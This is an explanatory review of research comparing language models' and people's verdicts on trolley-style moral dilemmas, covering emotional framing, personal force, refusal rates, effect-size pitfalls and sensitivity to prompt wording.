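# Language model verdicts on emotionally vivid dilemmas and emotional framing

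## Emotional patterns in human verdicts and how models are compared with them

Moral psychologists often study how people judge right and wrong by giving them short written dilemmas and asking for a verdict. One of their more consistent findings is that people's verdicts depend on more than an act's outcome. Two acts can each kill one person and save five, yet people will accept one much more readily than the other. People also tend to judge a harm differently when a story describes it vividly or names the victim. Many psychologists attribute these differences partly to emotion.

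A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. When given a dilemma, it usually returns a verdict, so researchers can run the same experiments on it that they run on people. The model may reproduce the human pattern, it may depart from it, or its verdicts may change with the wording in no consistent direction. Researchers need to know how people respond before they can tell these results apart.

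### The lever and the footbridge

In the lever case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track, next to a large stranger. Pushing the stranger off will kill him, but his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. The footbridge case is the standard example of a personal dilemma, in which the agent must harm someone directly. The lever case is an impersonal dilemma because the harm is indirect.

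A verdict is utilitarian if it endorses the harm for the sake of the better total outcome, and non-utilitarian if it rejects the harm despite that outcome. These labels describe the answer, whatever the motive. Someone may refuse to push because of principle, horror or habit.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) has the largest set of human answers, collected from 70,000 people in ten languages through the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed pulling the lever and 51% endorsed pushing the man off the footbridge. In the "loop" case, where the side track curves back toward the five and the one person's body stops the trolley, 72% endorsed the harm. The personal-impersonal gap is the share endorsing the harm in impersonal cases minus the share endorsing it in personal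 ones, so it is 30 points for the lever and footbridge cases.

Endorsement of the sacrifice followed the same order across the three cases in all 42 countries. The level of endorsement varied a good deal, and the footbridge answers looked especially open to cultural influence. The sample was also far from representative. Of the roughly 20,000 users who filled in a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues point out that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, which may help explain why half their users would push when most people in earlier reports refused. The order of the cases is therefore a more reliable benchmark for a model than the exact percentages. A model that endorses the push half the time matches these website users but would look permissive beside many other groups.

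### Why people treat the cases differently

One old explanation is that pushing a man off the footbridge uses him as a means, while pulling the lever merely puts someone in the trolley's way. Greene et al. (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, countered with the loop case, where a person's body also stops the trolley but most people still accept turning it. They proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of working a switch, and that this response drives the verdict.

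The proposal grew into the dual-process theory, in which a personal harm sets off a quick, automatic aversion, while slower, controlled reasoning compares the outcomes and favours saving the five. On the footbridge the two conflict, and the aversion usually decides the verdict. At the lever the aversion is weak, so the verdict largely follows from comparing the outcomes.

To test this, Greene's group scanned the brains of two sets of nine students as they responded to 60 dilemmas. The group classed a dilemma as personal if the act would foreseeably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, other than by deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Brain areas that earlier work had linked to emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas, and areas linked to working memory were less active. Students who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer, as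 expected if they were overriding an aversion. Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004) later reported in *The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment* that several frontal and parietal regions were more active when people gave utilitarian verdicts in difficult personal dilemmas.

Reanalysis did not support the response-time result. McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, found that a small number of the dilemmas produced the effect. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, conceded the point. Some of the personal "dilemmas" included no good reason for the harm, and people's quick rejections of them skewed the averages. When the two considerations really did conflict, response times did not differ.

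Greene kept the theory and defended it with other evidence. In a later experiment, a distracting second task slowed people's utilitarian verdicts but not their non-utilitarian ones. In another, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, gave about five times as many utilitarian verdicts as healthy subjects. This defence is reasonable because neither result depends on the faulty items. But studies of models also tend to report averages over mixed sets of dilemmas, so faulty items could distort their results too.

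A second reservation is that the 2001 definition of "personal" was a guess, which Greene and colleagues called a "first cut", and it combines several features. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) separated some of them using four versions of the footbridge dilemma. The agent pushed the man by hand, pushed him with a pole, dropped him through a trapdoor using a nearby switch, or did so using a distant switch. Neither touch nor distance made a detectable difference. People gave lower ratings when the agent used personal force, meaning that the agent's own muscles supplied the force that struck the victim. Mean ratings for the pole and the nearby switch differed by 0.40 pooled standard deviations (d = 0.40).

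Their second experiment also tested the role of intention. In one scenario, the agent has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and another man is in the way. Subjects judged it worse to push the man aside than to run and knock him off as a side effect, although he dies in both cases. Personal force affected their judgments only when the agent used it on purpose.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Personal force lowered acceptability in the Western, Southern and Eastern groups of countries alike. Its interaction with intention was clear only in the Western group. Their main analysis also dropped 80.6% of participants, many of them because they already knew the trolley problem. No such filter exists for a language model, whose training text almost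 certainly contains years of argument about trolleys. (Keeping the familiar participants in did not weaken the human interaction; if anything the effects grew.)

### Emotion about the case and emotion from elsewhere

The aversion in Greene's theory concerns the act being judged, such as distress at the thought of the man falling from the bridge. Psychologists call this integral emotion. Incidental emotion comes from another source, such as a mood. Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, note that both kinds influence judgment but that researchers have seldom studied them together. Greene's evidence includes a 2006 experiment on incidental emotion, in which Valdesolo and DeSteno put people in a positive mood before the dilemmas and got more utilitarian verdicts.

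Experiments on models have rough counterparts to both integral and incidental emotion. Emotional framing, which changes how emotionally a text describes a case while trying to keep the facts the same, corresponds to integral emotion. Telling a model to answer as if angry before giving it an unrelated case corresponds to incidental emotion.

It is hard to change how emotional a dilemma is without also changing morally relevant facts. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) had people rate 46 dilemmas for emotional arousal and found that arousal depended on personal force, on intention and on who benefits from the harm. These features might also matter morally. If a model rejects pushing someone in front of a trolley but accepts pulling a lever to divert it, we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the emotional difference or the moral difference explains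 them.

### How a model gives a verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. Near zero, it nearly always picks the most probable token. At 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same dilemma can get a yes on one run and a no on the next.

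Most of the models in these experiments have also gone through instruction tuning, further training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences. This trains the model to answer questions, but it can also make it cautious about killing, so it sometimes refuses to give a verdict. Researchers need to count these refusals separately. If a model answers yes 40 times, answers no 10 times and refuses 50 times, its endorsement rate is 40% of all replies but 80% of all verdicts. Counting the refusals as "no" therefore makes the model look much more squeamish than excluding them does.

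Researchers usually ask for a forced choice or a rating. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a forced choice. Its prompt describes two wrongs and instructs the model to reply only with the number of the worse one. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a rating from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Its prompt presents neutral, positive and negative versions of a situation together and asks the model to consider how much the added emotions change acceptability. This design makes small shifts easy to measure, but it also reveals the experiment's purpose, so a model trained to follow instructions may produce a shift because the prompt seems to call for one.

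The form of the question can also affect the answer. A model that leans toward "yes" whatever the content will look utilitarian when asked whether it is acceptable to push the man, and non-utilitarian when asked whether it is wrong to push him. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sets out to separate such leanings toward a word or a position from the stance itself. The usual precaution is to vary the form and average the answers. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), each of 22 models received every scenario in three question forms and two orders of the options, ten times each at temperature 1, for 60 answers per scenario. These repeated answers give a more precise estimate of one model's leanings, but they don't reflect the variation between people.

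### Four tests of a match

The basic measurement is the verdict shift, the change in a rating or in the probability of an answer when only the framing changes. The comparison between the lever and footbridge cases is less controlled because the act changes too, but the same four tests apply to the difference in verdicts.

The first test is whether a model's verdicts differ in the same direction as people's. When people endorse the push less than the lever, a model passes by doing the same. This is the easiest test to pass, and with a single pair of cases, a model has an even chance of passing by luck.

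The second thing to compare is the size of the gap. A model that always accepts pulling the lever and never accepts the push has a gap of 100 points, which is in the same direction as the human gap but more than three times as large. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) shows how a summary figure can hide differences in size. People in that experiment rated a person's character 1.23 points higher when the person disclosed something than when the person kept silent, and every model's ratings shifted in the same direction, though not always as far. In one comparison, the models' average character ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.95. But each correlation was based on only four averages, and across the experiment's measures the models typically differed from the human averages by 1.1 to 1.4 points on a six-point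 scale, about as much as the human shift itself.

The third test asks whether the shift falls on the same items as in people. An invented example shows why this needs checking separately. Suppose people and a model judge six dilemmas, with these percentages endorsing the harm:

| Dilemma | Kind | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | Impersonal | 80 | 95 |
| Redirect toxic fumes from five patients to one | Impersonal | 75 | 60 |
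| Vote for a policy that kills a few and saves many | Impersonal | 85 | 85 |
| Push the man off the footbridge | Personal | 50 | 20 |
| Throw someone off a sinking lifeboat | Personal | 40 | 90 |
| Smother a crying baby to save a hiding group | Personal | 60 | 40 |
| Average, impersonal | | 80 | 80 |
| Average, personal | | 50 | 50 |

The model's averages match the human averages exactly, as does the 30-point gap between them, but its verdicts on individual dilemmas are off by about 22 points on average. The personal dilemma it rates highest is the one people rate lowest, so its verdicts do not track what people respond to. A paper that reported only the bottom two rows would miss these differences and could claim a perfect match.

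*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) first confirmed that models track human judgments on 30 known moral scenarios, then reworded the scenarios slightly in ways that changed their meaning. The correlation between the models' judgments and people's dropped. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about equally. The models seem to have relied on the wording, which was nearly the same in both versions.

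The last test is whether the shift exceeds the noise floor, which is how much verdicts move when the wording changes without adding emotion or moral information. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested five neutral rewordings of the prompt and found a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 9.3% for a questionnaire about values and 2.5% for decisions in scenarios. If endorsement rates behaved the same way, a rate of 60% would have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points on the questionnaire and 1.5 in the scenarios. A 4-point shift under emotional framing would then be indistinguishable from noise on the questionnaire but fairly convincing in the scenarios. People's verdicts also move with order and wording, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* treats it as unsettled whether models are worse in this respect.

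The baseline rate of verdict changes depends on which edits count as neutral. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected 129,156 judgments from four models on everyday conflicts. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. This matters for emotional framing because the natural way to make a story more moving is to have one of the people in it tell it. A tearful first-person account differs from a dry third-person one in both emotion and point of view, so a researcher comparing them would need a dry first-person account as a control to separate the two effects.

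Passing all four tests would not be evidence that a model feels anything, because its training text is full of human verdicts that it could imitate without feeling aversion. Greene made a related point about people when he allowed that one system, rather than his two, could in principle produce the same verdicts by weighing the three criteria for a personal harm against a utilitarian principle. Models can also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) compared the reasons that people and models gave on 500 moral items. The models' reasons differed from people's in how much they focused on harm, respect, promises and desert, even where the models' labels matched the human majority. The case that emotion drives human verdicts needed more evidence than the verdicts themselves, including brain scans, studies of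 patients with damage to emotional regions of the brain, and experiments that interfered with people's judgments as they made them.

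## Greene's personal and impersonal dilemmas put to people and to GPT-3.5

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave Greene's dilemmas to 30 people and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They collected verdicts and justifications mainly to test whether readers could tell a model's moral reasoning from a person's. The verdicts also allow a direct comparison of the personal-impersonal gap, because people and models answered the same questions in the same format.

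### Sixty scenarios, thirty people and two models

The 60 scenarios come from Greene's 2004 study and are non-moral, impersonal or personal. Examples include whether it is appropriate to "wait for a promotion before buying a new computer" (non-moral), to "turn a runaway boxcar away from five people but towards one person" (impersonal), and to push someone off a bridge "to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five people" (personal). Each respondent answered yes or no and wrote a justification.

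The people came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, and 87% of them were in the UK. The models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Garcia and colleagues sent each scenario to each model 30 times at a temperature of 0.7, chosen so that the answers would vary roughly as people's do. They called the resulting sets of answers "agents". They then deleted replies with no clear verdict, such as "it depends". This removed 58 of the 3,600 replies from people and davinci-002, and 180 of the 3,600 from people and davinci-003. If both collections used the same human replies, at least 122 of the 180 came from davinci-003, about 7% of its output.

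People and both models endorsed the proposed act more often in impersonal scenarios than in personal ones. The difference was d = 0.69 for people, d = 2.23 for davinci-002 and d = 12.11 for davinci-003. The size of these gaps is harder to judge than their direction, because the paper gives the endorsement rates only in a chart, without percentages. According to the text, the models were no more utilitarian than the people, and davinci-003 was less so in the personal scenarios.

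### What an effect size of 12 means

The model's effect size of 12 is more than 17 times the human value and far above 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large. The two values are hard to compare, though, because d is a gap divided by a spread, and the spread means something different for people and for a model. Thirty people include strict and permissive ones, while thirty samples from davinci-003 all come from one model with one set of probabilities, so they differ only by chance.

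Suppose there are 20 dilemmas of each kind and the personal-impersonal gap is 12 percentage points for both people and a model. If people's individual endorsement rates have a standard deviation of 17 points, d is about 0.7. If the model gives its preferred answer to each dilemma 99.8% of the time, its endorsement rate has a standard deviation of only about 1 point from one sample to the next, and d is 12. These invented figures nearly reproduce the published values for people and davinci-003, even though the gap is the same for both.

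In general, with k dilemmas and a probability p of a yes on each, the standard deviation of a model's endorsement rate is √(Σp(1 − p))/k. As each p approaches 0 or 1, this shrinks towards zero and d grows without limit. Lowering the temperature pushes every p towards 0 or 1, so a researcher could raise d a great deal by changing that setting. Drawing more samples would also make the result more statistically significant by narrowing the uncertainty about this model on these 60 questions, but it would provide no evidence about other models or dilemmas.

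Repeated answers from newer models also vary little. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models each of 100 scenarios three times with their reasoning modes off and three times with them on. In each of these ten set-ups, the yes-or-no verdict changed between repeats on at most 7 scenarios, though three of the models ran at temperature zero, which leaves little room for change. Treating such repeats as separate participants would produce huge effect sizes for almost any difference between categories.

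Garcia and colleagues interpret the rise in d from 2.23 to 12.11 as greater sensitivity to personal framing in the newer model. They suggest a "correct answer" bias, in which training pushes a model towards socially accepted answers and makes its output less diverse. That explanation may well be right, but less diverse output would raise d even if the gap stayed the same. A fairer comparison would report the gap in percentage points and measure it against the variation between dilemmas, which people and models share.

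The choice of dilemmas also matters. One scenario in the set is about whether to leave a man by the roadside to protect a car's leather upholstery. davinci-003 answered that human life matters more than possessions, and hardly anyone would disagree. McGuire and colleagues objected to items of this kind. Among the personal scenarios, such items would lower a model's endorsement without posing a real dilemma. They would also make the samples more alike, because a confident model rejects them every time.

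### The human result before and after publication

In an earlier version of the study, *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) reported no statistical difference between people's endorsement of impersonal and personal acts, and wrote that the models seemed to follow "a different moral code". The published paper instead reports the same effect in people and models.

The human figures are identical in the preprint and the published paper (t = 2.8, d = 0.69), but the significance threshold changed. The preprint required a p-value below 0.001, while the published paper required one below 0.05, which the human result meets. The published paper gives no reason for the change. Its reading is still the better one, because missing a very strict threshold is not evidence that people treat the two categories alike. Both versions also report a Bayes factor of about 5, meaning the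 data are about five times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none. That is moderate support from a small sample, though it agrees with much larger studies.

The preprint also said that the models showed "much stronger utilitarian preferences than humans" in personal scenarios, but the published paper says they did not.

### Whose justifications readers preferred

In the main experiment, 153 new participants each read about 45 answers, roughly half of them from a model. They guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer, then said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. Garcia and colleagues averaged the two agreement responses into one score. Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time in the davinci-002 collection and 71% in the davinci-003 collection.

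In personal scenarios, readers agreed more with the models' answers than with people's (d = 0.49), though this preference was statistically clear only for davinci-003. They agreed more with people's answers in non-moral scenarios (d = 0.58) and showed no clear preference in impersonal ones.

The paper suggests that readers value deliberate reasoning when a case is hard. A simpler explanation is that they agreed with the verdicts. Davinci-003 rejected personal harms more often than people did, and many readers presumably reject them too. Since the agreement score combines verdict and justification, a model can score well by giving the popular answer, whatever its justification. The word analysis is consistent with this, since "lives" and "save" were associated with disagreement and "murder" with agreement.

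Readers agreed less, however, with answers they thought an AI had written, regardless of who had actually written them. This held in all three categories. In personal scenarios the overall effect was d = 0.50, but it was large for the davinci-002 collection (d = 0.84) and close to zero for the davinci-003 collection (d = 0.11). Because readers were guessing at authorship, their belief may have lowered their agreement, or disliking an answer may have led them to conclude that a machine wrote it. An experiment that labelled answers "human" or "AI" at random could separate the two explanations.

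Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's justifications to be shorter and include typos, then showed the new versions to 77 more readers. In personal scenarios, readers guessed correctly less than 60% of the time and no longer leaned towards the model's answers. But they still agreed less with whatever they believed an AI had written.

### Newer models on the lever and the footbridge

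The paper warns that its results are a snapshot of GPT-3.5. The evidence on newer models comes from smaller sets of dilemmas, which usually include the lever and footbridge cases.

Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, put both cases to eight models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They asked each model to analyse the case and pressed it for a choice if it offered none. Seven chose to pull the lever. Of those seven, six refused to push the man and Gemini chose to push him. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in either case.

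Among the seven models that gave verdicts, endorsement fell from 100% to 14%. That 86-point gap is nearly three times the 30-point gap that Awad and colleagues found among website users, but the two figures measure different things. Eight models trained on much of the same text are not equivalent to eight independent people, and reporting one choice per model hides how close that choice was. A model with a 55% chance of refusing to push and one with a 99% chance would usually both be recorded as refusing.

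The models gave familiar reasons. GPT-5's answer cited an objection to direct intentional killing, and Claude's cited an objection to using a person as an instrument. Gemini's answer was that the numbers were the same in both cases and that it could not reproduce the emotional weight people attach to pushing someone. Neuman and colleagues argue that the models lack any bodily aversion to pushing. They think the pattern the models share reflects how human cultures describe personal force, possibly reinforced by safety training.

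Results are more mixed when models are compared with a specific human group. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) gave ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios that Iranian bilinguals had already answered. Both models refused to push the man off the footbridge. Of those who read the case in Persian, 37% would push him, compared with 35% in English and 50% in Arabic. The paper's results table lists each model's single answer as "100%", which treats one sample as a whole group, the reverse of the problem with GPT-3.5.

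When the question offered a switch as well as the push, both models chose the switch. Among people, 34% chose the switch and 39% chose to do nothing. Barabadi and colleagues conclude that the models often avoided direct personal harm and that people were more willing to endorse it in some cases. The ratings show how much this depends on the case. The scale runs from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), and the human means below are calculated from the published distributions for people who read the scenarios in Persian.

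| Act | People | ChatGPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture a kidnapper to find abducted children | 3.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Use a comatose patient's organs to save five | 3.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Shoot an employee to save the others | 1.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Take a young man off a ventilator to save five | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| Swerve into an elderly woman to spare a mother and her children | 2.8 | 3 | 6 |

Both models were much stricter than people about torture and organ-taking. On the ventilator and the car crash, Claude Sonnet was far more permissive than people, and ChatGPT-4 was close to them. Claude Sonnet's differences from people largely cancel out in the average over the five acts, which is 3.2 for Claude Sonnet and 2.8 for people. The models seem to react to particular kinds of act, perhaps ones that safety training targets, such as torture.

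Barabadi and colleagues also compared model versions. ChatGPT-4 and GPT-5 made the same choice 82% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 did so 71% of the time. Each version gave only one answer to each dilemma, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

The newest models in these comparisons are Madur's five, which include GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. All five permitted pulling the lever, but they disagreed about the footbridge. So refusing to push is common but not universal among recent models, and *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) shows that the answer can also depend on how the question is worded. None of the comparisons includes a model from the second half of 2026.

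Madur mainly compared each model's quick answers with its answers when a reasoning mode was switched on. Reasoning changed the majority verdict on only 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, although dual-process theory might suggest that more deliberation would produce more utilitarian verdicts. But the providers' settings differ widely, with Claude averaging 33 tokens of reasoning per answer and Qwen3.5 averaging 2,639. The test also covered all kinds of moral question, so it reveals little about personal dilemmas in particular.

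### An early result and the words "push him"

Models gave different verdicts on the lever and footbridge cases before GPT-3.5 was in wide use. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi, a system the Allen Institute for AI trained on 1.7 million examples of human moral judgments. Delphi answered "It's ok" to pulling the switch and "It's not ok" to pushing the man.

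Fraser and colleagues were surprised that Delphi accepted pulling the switch, because it had rejected every questionnaire item that justified harming someone for a greater good. It also rejected the sacrifice in all eight of the other dilemmas they tried. They suggested that the "more directly violent wording" of "push him", compared with "pull the switch", might explain why Delphi answered the two cases differently. If so, the model was responding to the violence of the verb and did not need to represent personal force or intention.

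They did not test the idea, which would require describing the push in mild terms and the lever in violent ones while keeping the acts the same. If the model's verdicts depended on the wording rather than the acts, vocabulary would explain its personal-impersonal gap. The same doubt applies to Greene's full set, where personal scenarios tend to use more violent language because the acts in them are more violent.

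### Memory of famous dilemmas

A model may also have learned the usual answers from its training text. Textbooks and papers have reported for decades that most people would pull the lever and that far fewer would push the man. The model could then reproduce the human pattern, give the standard reasons for it and repeat itself almost exactly from one sample to the next.

Some replies show signs of such knowledge. Neuman and colleagues found that their models routinely recognised the trolley problem and described the controversies around it before choosing. They warn that models may respond to famous cases with rehearsed summaries. In response to Madur's question about the lever, GPT-5.5 remarked that the one worker was not a means in the same way "as in some other trolley variants", although the question had mentioned no other variants.

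Memorised answers can't explain every verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose to push the man despite having been trained on the literature, and the five newer models did not all give the same verdict on the footbridge case. Madur argues that memorised consensus is less likely to settle cases that philosophers still dispute. But both sides of those disputes have published answers, and models may differ in which they repeat. Memorisation is a greater concern for the GPT-3.5 result, because Greene's 60 scenarios have become a standard test and have circulated for two decades.

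Bago and colleagues left out people who already knew the trolley problem, but researchers testing models have to change the dilemmas instead. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) did this with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It used a model to retell each post without the forum's typical language, then asked the model three times whether the new version came from that forum. Only 7.2% of the posts passed all three checks. This filter only reduces the problem, because a model might still recall the verdict on a story even if it fails to name the source.

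The other option is to generate new dilemmas. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) took this approach with both people and models. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a generator that varies three features independently: whether the agent uses personal force, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the agent benefits. Each of their 23 basic dilemmas therefore comes in eight versions. Greene's categories combine such features, but this design lets a researcher change personal force alone, in a story without a well-known answer.

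The generator also draws each scene, so a written dilemma can be compared with a picture of it. Yang and colleagues varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost. In text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when ten lives would be lost for each one saved, and about 60% of the time when ten would be saved for each one lost. With pictures, the rate stayed between 30% and 35% whatever the ratio. LLaVA 34B acted about 10% of the time in text and almost always with pictures.

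Yang and colleagues compare this to fast, intuitive thinking in people. In Greene's account, a more vivid harm should make people less willing to sacrifice someone, but LLaVA's answers shifted strongly toward sacrifice. They look more like a failure to process the numbers than an aversion to the harm.

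## The lever and the footbridge asked in four wordings

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put the lever and footbridge cases to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini. GPT-4o answers directly, while OpenAI trained o1-mini, a reasoning model, to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Each model received each case 1,000 times. The researchers began the lever prompt with "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and told the model to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt had the same form.

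The percentages below separate evasive replies, which discuss the dilemma without choosing, from outright refusals to answer.

| Case and model | Yes | No | Evasive | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, GPT-4o | 41.5 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 1.7 |
| Lever, o1-mini | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 89.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 33.1 |

The reasoning model gave more utilitarian verdicts in both cases, which Pfeffer and colleagues called a "utilitarian turn". Dual-process theory makes that reading appealing, because a model that reasons before answering seems to resemble a person who has had time to override a quick aversion.

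The theory holds that aversion mainly affects personal harms, so it also predicts that deliberation will raise endorsement of the push more than endorsement of the lever, narrowing the personal-impersonal gap. The result depends on whether replies without a verdict are counted. As a share of all replies, the gap widens from 41.5 points for GPT-4o to 59.1 for o1-mini. Among replies that gave a verdict, GPT-4o endorsed the lever 57% of the time and never endorsed the push, while o1-mini endorsed the lever 100% of the time and the push 67% of the time, so the gap narrows from 57 points to 33.

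The two models differ in more than reasoning. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) tested both, along with the full-sized reasoning model o1, on dilemmas about self-driving cars. The answers from o1 followed a pattern similar to GPT-4o's, while o1-mini had an extremely strong preference for saving the larger group. If reasoning produced the utilitarian verdicts, o1 should have shown that preference too. The difference may come from o1-mini's size or its training.

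Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they had not varied their prompts. Two of them had reason to expect that wording could affect the answers, because they had co-written *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). For that paper, the three researchers asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether to sacrifice one life to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, though the prompts differed only in wording.

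### One gap for each wording

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich repeated the experiment in March 2026 with four OpenAI models: GPT-4o; GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that answers directly; and the reasoning models o3-mini and o3. The replication left out o1-mini, which OpenAI had retired, and again used 1,000 requests per model and dilemma. A second experiment used 100 requests for each combination of model, dilemma and wording, which leaves a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

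The first of the four wordings was the original prompt. A reversed version offered "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No". A described version replaced the dilemma's name with a full account of the situation. The fourth, which Himmelreich calls neutral, kept the name but replaced "Should I" with a question about whether the act was "morally permissible".

Each cell below subtracts the percentage of replies endorsing the push from the percentage endorsing the lever to give the personal-impersonal gap.

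| Model | Original | Reversed order | Described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 − 0 = 14 | 14 − 0 = 14 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 99 − 0 = 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 − 7 = 93 | 88 − 0 = 88 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − 92 = 8 |
| o3-mini | 100 − 2 = 98 | 100 − 2 = 98 | 100 − 71 = 29 | 100 − 53 = 47 |
| o3 | 86 − 5 = 81 | 94 − 6 = 88 | 94 − 43 = 51 | 97 − 9 = 88 |

All sixteen gaps point in the same direction as the human gap, but their sizes vary widely. GPT-4o-mini has a gap of 100 points when the prompt describes the case and 8 points when it asks about permissibility. A researcher who used only one prompt could have reported either that the model always rejects pushing or that how the man dies makes little difference to its verdicts. o3-mini has a gap of 29 points in the described wording, close to the 30 points that Awad and colleagues found among people, but a gap of 98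 points in the original wording. The ranking of the models also changes with the wording. GPT-4o has the smallest gap in the original wording and ties for the largest in the described one.

The lever results count against the claim about reasoning. GPT-4o-mini endorsed pulling the lever 100% of the time in the original wording without any reasoning, and all four models endorsed it at least 94% of the time in the described and neutral wordings. Himmelreich thinks part of the claim holds for the footbridge, because both reasoning models endorsed the push far more often than the other two when the prompt described the case. That support is weak, because it comes from two models of each kind and GPT-4o-mini was the most permissive model under the neutral wording. Madur provides better evidence by switching reasoning on and off within the same model, which changed few verdicts.

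Not all of this variation is noise. "Should I push him?" and "Is it permissible to push him?" are different questions, and someone can consistently think that a sacrifice is allowed but not required. GPT-4o-mini's jump from 7% to 92% might partly reflect that distinction, although o3 rose only from 5% to 9%. The description also states the numbers and spells out the killing, which a model given only the dilemma's famous name would have to recall. If spelling out the killing triggered anything like a human aversion, endorsement of the push should have fallen, but it rose steeply in the two reasoning models.

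### Refusals that look like moral objections

GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in only 14% of its replies, mainly because most replies contained no verdict. It said no in 17%, was evasive in 48% and refused outright in 21%. Among the replies that gave a verdict, 45% endorsed the lever.

Let Y be the share of yes replies and R the share of replies without a verdict. If the model had always given a verdict, its endorsement rate would lie between Y (if every missing verdict had been a no) and Y + R (if every one had been a yes). For GPT-4o on the lever, that range is 14% to 83%. For o3-mini on the footbridge in the original wording, 2% of replies were yes, 12% were no and 86% were refusals, so the range is 2% to 88%. Since o3-mini always endorsed the lever, the gap between its lever and footbridge rates under that wording could be anywhere from 12 to 98 points.

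Himmelreich concludes that refusals hide a utilitarian disposition. This looks right for the lever, because GPT-4o endorsed pulling it almost every time once it stopped refusing. On the footbridge, however, the results depended on the wording. Reversing the order of "Yes" and "No" cut o3-mini's refusals from 86% to 52%, and its "no" answers rose by the same 34 points while its "yes" answers stayed at 2%. The same change cut o3's refusals from 55% to 28%, again with nearly all of the difference going to "no". But describing the case removed o3-mini's refusals and brought its endorsement to 71%. So one cannot assume which verdict a model would have given when it refused.

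Refusals don't explain the whole rise under the described wording either. With refusals excluded, o3's endorsement of the push rose from 11% in the original wording to at least 61% in the described one, and o3-mini's rose from 14% to at least 71%, though the o3-mini baseline is based on only 14 verdicts.

The cause of GPT-4o's refusals is also less clear than the paper suggests. Himmelreich says the advisory form, "Should I pull the lever?", triggered safety training. But the wording that described the dilemma also asked "Should I" and got 100% endorsement. Either describing the dilemma or asking about permissibility was enough to end the refusals, so the trigger may have been the combination of asking for advice and only naming the dilemma. No wording in the experiment both described the dilemma and asked about permissibility, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

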